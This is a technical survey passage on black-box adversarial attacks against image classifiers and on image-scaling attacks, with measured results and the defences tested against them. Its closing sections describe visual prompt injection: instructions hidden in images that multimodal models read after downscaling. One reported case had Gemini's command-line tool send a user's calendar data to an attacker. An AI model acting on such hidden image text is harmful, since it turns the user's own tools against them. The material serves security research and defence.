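A coarse grid also forces a larger perturbation. Guo and colleagues measured this in their 2018 paper on low-frequency perturbations. They gave a white-box attack exact gradients but let it use only the lowest-frequency DCT coefficients. The last column converts their mean squared errors into a typical change per pixel value.

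| Coefficients per side | Dimensions | Attack success | Typical change, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 |
| 28 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 |
| 14 | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| 7 | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 |

The attack still succeeds on every image with 28 coefficients per side, and the change it needs is only about 60% larger, but with seven per side it often fails.

### The low-frequency boundary attack

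Guo and colleagues applied the idea to the boundary attack, an early label-only method. The attack starts from random noise that the target misclassifies and moves it gradually towards the original photograph. At each step it adds random noise, restores the previous distance to the photograph, moves slightly closer, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. The low-frequency version makes the added noise by drawing random values for the lowest-frequency DCT coefficients and transforming them back into pixels.

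The table gives the median number of queries for successful attacks on a ResNet-50. The boundary attack is untargeted and succeeds when the mean squared error falls below 0.001, a typical change of about 8 levels out of 255 per pixel value. The NES attack is targeted and uses the classifier's scores.

| Attack | Ordinary noise | Low-frequency noise |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 4,020 | 1,128 |
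| NES | 22,389 | 12,444 |

The noise accounts for only part of the fourfold gain in the first row, because Guo and colleagues also fixed the size of the noise step, which reduced the queries per step from two to one. They changed only the noise in the NES attack, so its gain of slightly less than twofold is a better measure of the noise's effect.

The boundary attack's query count may also be too low. To choose how many frequencies to use, the attack runs four searches in parallel, covering a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the frequencies along each axis, and drops the worse half every 500 steps. The four searches would use 2,000 queries before the first cut, but the median is 1,128. Either most attacks finished before the first cut, or the median leaves out some of the parallel searches.

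Guo and colleagues also tested image-transformation defences by putting JPEG compression or rounding to three bits per colour in front of the classifier. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress in 30,000 queries, probably because compression and rounding masked the effect of its fine noise. The low-frequency attack reduced the average mean squared error to about 0.001. It didn't need to know which defence was in place, because the classifier's outputs already included the defence's effect.

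The attack still needed many more queries against these defences than against the undefended network, where half of the successful attacks reached 0.001 within 1,128 queries.

### Choosing the resolution

Guo and colleagues found no single best resolution. Random noise of a fixed size fooled the ResNet-50 most often with 28 frequencies per side. For NES, which was not very sensitive to the choice, Guo and colleagues used 112 per side. The boundary attack progressed quickly for about 2,500 steps and then stalled when it kept more frequencies. It was slower when it kept fewer, but eventually found smaller perturbations.

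Ilyas and colleagues had used square tiles instead of frequencies. Their attack stores a gradient estimate with one value per colour for each tile of six by six pixels, so it has about 36 times fewer values to learn. In each round it creates two directions, one by adding a small random pattern to the estimate and the other by subtracting it. It enlarges both, queries the target along each, and shifts the estimate towards the one that raised the loss more. Carrying the estimate over from one step to the next also helps, because consecutive gradients have a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

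They tested the running estimate with and without tiles on Inception v3, with at most 10,000 queries per image. The averages cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | Average queries, L∞ | Failures, L∞ | Average queries, L2 | Failures, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| Running estimate | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,690 | 30.4% |
| Running estimate with tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,858 | 15.5% |

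Tiles cut failures by half or more and queries by about a third. However, the full attack did not always outperform NES. On VGG16 under the L2 norm, it failed on 17.2% of images, compared with 11.6% for NES. Ilyas and colleagues had tuned the settings on Inception v3 and did not adjust them for VGG16.

QEBA fixes the grid at a quarter of the image's width. Li and colleagues compared three subspaces of 9,408 dimensions each: one from bilinear enlargement, one from low DCT frequencies, and one learned from the gradients of five other networks on 280,000 images. Their baseline, HopSkipJumpAttack, uses the same kind of estimator at full resolution. The table shows how often each targeted attack on a ResNet-18 reduced the mean squared error to 0.001.

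| Queries | Full resolution | Bilinear grid | Low frequencies | Learned subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

The test covered 50 pairs of images, so the small differences between the three subspaces mean little. Learning a subspace from other networks brought no visible benefit over plain enlargement, which needs no other network. *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) later extended the theory to nonlinear ways of enlarging the pattern and gave conditions under which each kind is better.

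An attacker can also find the scale by experiment. *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves that a best scale exists, because a larger grid captures more of the gradient but spreads the queries over more dimensions. The attack starts with a small grid, such as 7 by 7, and runs 1,000 queries per image on a set of validation images. It then tries 14 by 14, then 28 by 28, and continues as long as the average distance to the original images falls. When the distance rises, it goes back one size. Zhang and colleagues found the best scale to be relatively stable across models and datasets, so an attacker may be able to reuse it.

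They also train an image generator on gradients from any available network and use it to turn the small random grids into full-size patterns. According to their theory, the estimate improves when the generator amplifies the direction of the true gradient more than other directions. This loses part of the advantage of query attacks, because the attacker again needs a network that provides gradients.

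A source model can help a good deal. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks, and the best score-based attack and the best label-only attack both combined queries with information from a source model. RayS, which works from coarse to fine in a different way, did best among the label-only attacks that search at random without a source model.

### Searching over signs

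RayS looks for the pattern of +1s and −1s along which an image has to move the shortest distance to change its label. It starts with +1 everywhere and measures that distance. It then flips the signs in one half of the list of pixel values, then the other half, then each quarter, and so on, keeping a flip only if the distance shrinks. If the best pattern for a four-pixel classifier is (1, 1, −1, −1), flipping the second half finds it at once. If the best pattern is (1, −1, 1, −1), flipping either half doesn't shorten the distance, and the attack has to test single pixels. ADBA, a later version, saves queries by comparing two flips directly instead of measuring the distance for each.

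Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, keep the search over signs but choose a better starting pattern. Their attack, DPAttack, takes it from the frequency statistics of the clean image:

1. Convert the image to one brightness and two colour channels, divide it into small blocks, for example 8 by 8 pixels, and apply the DCT to each block.
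2. For each frequency in each channel, measure how much its coefficient varies from block to block.
3. Draw random coefficients with the same spread and transform them back into pixels.
4. Keep only the sign of each pixel value.

This uses no queries. Photographs vary most at low frequencies, so the pattern consists mainly of coherent patches. The table shows how large a change, on a scale from 0 to 1, each starting pattern needs on average to fool a ResNet-50.

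| Starting pattern | L∞ distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| +1 everywhere, as in RayS | 0.518 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 |
| Stretches of alternating sign | 0.108 |
| Random coloured squares | 0.091 |
| The image's frequency statistics | 0.078 |

Most of the improvement comes from using a pattern with some kind of patches. A pattern of stretches with alternating sign, which uses no information about the image's frequencies, does nearly as well as one that uses it.

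Liu and colleagues justify the frequency statistics by showing that networks tend to be most sensitive at the frequencies where clean images vary most. In the brightness channel, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 for a vision transformer but only 0.03 for the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's correlation was above 0.9 in the two colour channels, but Liu and colleagues report that networks are much less sensitive to changes in colour than in brightness.

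### What the theory supports

One of Liu and colleagues' theorems says that the starting pattern s should agree with the signs of the true gradient more often than chance:

$$\frac{1}{d}\, \mathbb{E}\big[s \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)\big] \;\ge\; \gamma - \varepsilon_{sur}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin \rho_i$$

Here ρᵢ is the correlation at pixel value i between the random pattern and a stand-in for the gradient, and ε_sur is the error from using the stand-in. If the stand-in were perfect, a correlation of 0.1 at every pixel value would make 53% of the signs agree.

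But matching the strength of each frequency does not create such a correlation. The random draw is as likely to produce a pattern as its exact opposite, so on average it agrees with any given gradient no better than chance. The theorem therefore does not explain why Liu and colleagues measured better alignment for these patterns than for other starting patterns.

Coarse noise can align more strongly with the gradient or against it. For the blurred four-pixel classifier, random signs on two-pixel blocks have an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.5 with the gradient, compared with 0.375 for random signs on single pixels. If a pattern points against the gradient, a search that flips signs can correct it.

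DPAttack preserves the patches during its search by grouping neighbouring values that start with the same sign into runs and flipping whole runs. This reduces about 150,000 values to roughly 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000 runs for blocks 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide. The search method matters as much as the starting pattern. With 500 queries against a vision transformer, the frequency-based start succeeded on 75.5% of images when the attack used ADBA's halving search, the same rate as starting with +1 everywhere. The frequency-based start succeeded on 85.5% when the attack searched over runs instead.

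A second theorem shows that halving needs at least on the order of log₂(d/|B|) tests to isolate a block of |B| values where the gradient has one sign, or about 17 tests for a single value in a 224×224 colour image. For the search over runs, the number of tests is on the order of the number of runs that overlap the block. The proof assumes that the gradient's signs form coherent blocks, but Liu and colleagues found that the strongest 2% of gradient entries in convolutional networks change sign at almost every pixel. Flipping a run of several pixels cannot match such a pattern, so the search mainly recovers the coarse part of the gradient.

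### Results with very few queries

DPAttack's advantage is largest when the attacker has few queries. The table gives untargeted success rates on 200 ImageNet images against a ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 0.05. The DPAttack figures include the queries it uses to choose a block size for each image.

| Query limit | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
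| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 200 | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DPAttack with a block size fixed in advance succeeded on 37% of images within ten queries. On four commercial image-labelling services, the version that chooses the block size succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, using about 20 queries on average. ADBA succeeded on 33% to 83% with the same query budget.

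The advantage is much smaller against an adversarially trained ImageNet network. With 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images, or 50.5% with a fixed block size, compared with 45.0% for ADBA and 44.5% for RayS. These differences could be due to chance, since the test used 200 images.

Liu and colleagues also tested Blacklight, a defence that compares incoming queries and flags an attack when too many are nearly identical. Blacklight detected 76.5% of DPAttack's attempts. When they added random noise to each query, it detected none, and the attack succeeded on 43% of images within 100 queries. Blacklight detected the rival attacks at least 95% of the time, but they did not add the same noise to those attacks' queries. The comparison therefore does not show that searching over coarse patterns helps an attacker avoid detection.

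## Can the resizing step itself be exploited?

The attacks described so far all use the classifier, either its gradient or its outputs. An image-scaling attack uses only the resizing step before it. Most classifiers accept images of one fixed size, often 224 or 299 pixels wide, so the surrounding system shrinks larger pictures first. An attacker who knows the resizing method and the final size can make a picture that looks harmless at full size but becomes a different picture when shrunk.

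The attacker deliberately causes aliasing by adding fine detail that resizing turns into coarse detail. The classifier correctly labels the resized image, so adversarial training doesn't help.

### Counting the pixels that the resize reads

The earliest description of such an attack, *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), uses a picture four pixels wide that a program shrinks to two pixels wide by keeping one pixel in every four. The other three can have any value without affecting the result.

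With larger scaling factors, an attacker can change an even smaller share of the picture. Suppose a system shrinks a picture from 1,792×1,792 pixels to 224×224, a factor of eight in each direction. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies only one pixel from each block of 64. An attacker who overwrites those 50,176 pixels changes under 2% of the picture but controls the whole result. Bilinear scaling with a fixed 2×2 window reads four pixels in each block, or about 6%, while area averaging reads all 64.

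The number of pixels the resizer reads determines how well the attacker can hide the change. Suppose every pixel in a block has the value 200 and the attacker wants the shrunken pixel to be 100. The table gives the change with the smallest L2 norm. The last column is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of how closely two images match. A higher PSNR means a closer match.

| Method | Pixels changed by 100 | Root-mean-square change over the block | PSNR |
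|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 of 64 | 12.5 | 26.2 dB |
| Bilinear, 2×2 window | 4 of 64 | 25 | 20.2 dB |
| Area averaging | 64 of 64 | 100 | 8.1 dB |

(The bilinear row assumes that the sampling point falls midway between four pixels, which gives each the same weight.)

Under area averaging, the block's pixels have to darken by 100 on average, so a viewer sees the hidden picture too. The attacker could concentrate the change by turning half the pixels black, but that would be at least as obvious.

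Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give the general rule. If the resize uses a window σ pixels wide and shrinks by a factor β in each direction, the share of pixels it reads is at most

$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2$$

Bicubic scaling with a fixed four-by-four-pixel window uses at most a quarter of a picture's pixels when it shrinks the width and height by a factor of eight. Because the window is fixed, an attacker can reduce this share by submitting a larger picture.

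Resizing methods with the same name can read different numbers of pixels in different libraries. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, OpenCV and TensorFlow used a bilinear window two pixels wide regardless of the scaling factor. Pillow widened the window to twice the factor, so neighbouring windows overlapped and every pixel affected the result. Pillow's nearest-neighbour method still read only one pixel per block.

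### From one block to a whole picture

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, made the attack automatic. Given a source picture S and a smaller target picture T, the attack looks for the smallest change Δ that makes the shrunken result match the target:

$$\min_{\Delta} \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta) - T\|_\infty \le \tau$$

The tolerance τ was 1% of the maximum pixel value. Common resizing methods are linear, so scale(X) can be written as LXR, where L shrinks the columns and R shrinks the rows. The program then solves a series of small optimisation problems, none of which involves a classifier.

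Xiao and colleagues found that the default resizing methods in three popular deep learning frameworks were vulnerable. They also tested four commercial image-recognition services, whose resizing methods they could work out because only a few are in common use. They hid a sheep in each of 935 pictures of other subjects. The services from Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top label every time. Microsoft Azure tagged more than 60% of the pictures "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

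That test measured the services' answers but not whether people noticed the sheep. The services shrank the 800-by-600-pixel pictures by factors of only about two to four. Quiring and colleagues later asked 36 people what they could see in attacked pictures. With the fixed windows of OpenCV and TensorFlow, most attacks went unnoticed at factors above five, but many were visible at smaller factors. Some of the 935 pictures may therefore have looked tampered with.

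An attacker could also use hidden pictures to get banned content past an automatic filter or to plant misleading examples in training data. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) studies the second use. In August 2020, TU Braunschweig (2020) quoted Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, as saying that nobody had yet reported a real attack.

### Why blurring before shrinking protects here

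Xiao and colleagues note that filtering a picture before shrinking it disrupts their attack, but an attacker who knows the filter may be able to account for it. A linear blur followed by a linear resize is equivalent to a single linear resize with a wider window, so the attacker can optimise against the combination exactly.

Knowing the blur filter doesn't make an image-scaling attack easier to hide, though. An attacker can fool a classifier behind a blur by changing lower frequencies, which the blur lets through. But in an image-scaling attack, the full-size picture has to look different from the shrunken one, and viewers see low frequencies too. If the blur removes everything too fine for the smaller grid, the shrunken picture can contain only coarse patterns that are also present at full size.

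The blur has to be wide enough for the shrinking factor. With the small blur [1/4, 1/2, 1/4] along both axes, nearest-neighbour shrinking by a factor of eight uses nine pixels per block instead of one. This lowers the PSNR of the best attack on the block of 200s from 26.2 dB to 17.7 dB, which is worse for the attacker, but area averaging lowers it much further, to 8.1 dB.

Quiring and colleagues tested wide windows against attackers who knew about them. Against Pillow, the ordinary attack usually produced the target label, but people always spotted the hidden picture. The adaptive attack let two pixels change freely and the others by at most 10 levels. It never succeeded against bilinear scaling and succeeded once in 120 attempts against bicubic scaling, leaving obvious traces.

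They built two attacks on area averaging, one that spread the change over each block and one that changed as few pixels as possible. Both always produced the target label, but the average PSNR was only 8.6 and 6.7 dB, close to the 8.1 dB in the example. Choosing source pictures that already resembled the target raised the averages to 16 and 12 dB, but the target was still visible in every picture.

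Area averaging dilutes the planted pixels but doesn't remove them. In the nearest-neighbour example, it would leave a change of about 1.6 levels per shrunken pixel. The hidden label disappears, but the remaining noise can still make the classifier mislabel the original picture.

### Reconstructing the pixels

Quiring and colleagues also propose a defence that removes the planted values. It replaces each pixel that the resize will read with the median of a surrounding window, leaving out other such pixels. In the example, the planted 100 is surrounded by 200s, so the filter restores it to 200. A faster version uses a random pixel from the window instead of the median.

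No ordinary attack succeeded against either version. The median version recovered the original label for at least 99.6% of attacked pictures and kept the right label for at least 98.9% of unaltered ones. The random version recovered 88% to 98% of the original labels.

To defeat a median filter, an attacker has to change about half the pixels in each window so that the median equals the planted value. The filter worked until the attacker could change 40% of each window, and changing 20% already left clear traces. Median filters did much worse against adversarial perturbations, which need only small changes, whereas replacing one picture with another takes large ones.

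### Hiding a perturbation instead of a picture

That protection weakens when the attacker hides only a small adversarial perturbation. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) combined image-scaling attacks with adversarial perturbations in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*. They searched for a perturbation by querying the classifier for labels, and chose search patterns that used the pixels the resizing step reads.

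The median's weakness is that an attacker can shift it slightly by changing only a few pixels. In a window with the whole-number values from 96 to 104, the median is 100. Raising it to 200 means changing five pixels by about 100 each, but raising it to 102 means changing only two, from 100 and 101 to 102.

The table shows Gao and colleagues' results on a ResNet-50 with pictures that the system shrank by a factor of three. They used HopSkipJumpAttack with 10,000 queries per picture. The size of the perturbation is its L2 norm divided by the shrinking factor, which makes pictures of different sizes comparable.

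| Attack | Median perturbation | Success within a limit of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| On the classifier alone | 1.78 | 33.0% |
| Through the resize | 0.45 | 74.0% |
| Through the median filter and the resize | 1.24 | 39.2% |

The median filter removed most, but not all, of the advantage. Gao and colleagues had to replace the median with a weighted average when computing their search patterns. Without that change, success through the filter fell to 19.0%.

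On a face classifier, the perturbation fell from 5.26 without resizing to 1.73 at a factor of three and 1.03 at a factor of five, almost exactly a third and a fifth of the original value. One would expect this if each sampling point falls on a single pixel, because the attacker can then apply the same perturbation to the sampled pixels and leave the rest of a larger picture unchanged.

Gao and colleagues could not exploit the resizing step when the random filter came before it, even with full access to the system. Choosing a random pixel from a window gives every pixel equal weight on average, as area averaging does. The classifier is still vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples, but the resizing step no longer makes them easier to hide.

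Small perturbations also escape some detectors. Detectors such as *Decamouflage* (2020) look for signs of a hidden picture, for example by shrinking and enlarging the image and measuring how much it changes. Gao and colleagues' examples changed no more than ordinary pictures did. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports reliable detection even against adaptive attackers, but this result is for attacks that replace the whole shrunken picture.

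### Hidden instructions in multimodal systems

An attacker can also use the shrunken copy to pass text to a multimodal model, which can read writing in a picture. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes images with hidden instructions that became legible only after shrinking. A model may follow such instructions as if the user had written them, a problem known as prompt injection.

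The company demonstrated the attack on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant, and on the AI service Genspark. In one case, Gemini's command-line tool sent a user's calendar data to an attacker. This also required a setting that let the tool act through connected services without asking the user. The demonstrations came without success rates, so they show that deployed systems had the weakness but not how reliably an attacker could exploit it.

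Trail of Bits advises against relying on a less vulnerable resizing method. It recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users the exact picture the model receives, and asking them to confirm any sensitive action. Confirmation limits the damage from hidden text however the text got into the picture. Area averaging is still a sensible precaution where shrinking is unavoidable, since the adaptive tests support its use against aliasing.

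In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) repeatedly adjust the image based on the model's answers. Their evidence is weak. They tested only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 20 images. In the abstract, they report 84.5% success, against 32.1% for non-adaptive attacks, but in the results section they report 87% and 91% for two search methods and give no figures for non-adaptive attacks.

Zeeshan and Satti report no test of the same altered pictures without shrinking, so the attack's success may not depend on resizing. Success was similar for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling, whereas an attack based on aliasing normally has to be tailored to the scaling method. They call the changes imperceptible, but the average root-mean-square change was 18 to 22 levels out of 255, and they report no test with viewers.

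### Text that a blur does not remove

Shrinking a picture can also change its apparent meaning without aliasing. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to work text into busy textures such as foliage and woven cloth. An attack succeeded if a model reported the text after the picture was shrunk but not when it was 512 pixels wide. The table gives the average over four commercial models, on 300 pictures.

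| Width after shrinking | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

Filtering made almost no difference. In a separate test on 100 pictures, the attack succeeded 68% of the time with no defence and 67% with each of area averaging, a 3×3 median filter and a Gaussian blur with σ = 1. The blur result is consistent with the wavelengths involved. A picture 64 pixels wide can't hold waves shorter than two pixels, which correspond to 16 pixels at the original size, and this blur keeps about 93% of the amplitude of a 16-pixel wave along one axis. The text is already in the full-size picture as a coarse pattern, and shrinking removes the texture that distracts from it. A blur strong enough to erase the text would also erase much of what the small picture is meant to show.

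The effect is small at the input sizes that most classifiers use. A model can also read a hidden instruction without following it. When Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages, Gemini 3 Flash read the hidden instruction in 67.7% of cases but took a relevant harmful action in only 4.0%, compared with 2.3% for the baseline, a difference of five cases in 300.

Zhao and colleagues' own defence compares the full-size picture with nine shrunken versions and rejects the picture if text consistently appears only in the small ones. It reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 attacked pictures. After they retrained the attack on examples that had escaped the detector, the defence reduced the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on 40 new pictures. It rejected none of the 110 clean pictures in the two tests. They retrained the attack only once, so further retraining might make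 it more successful.
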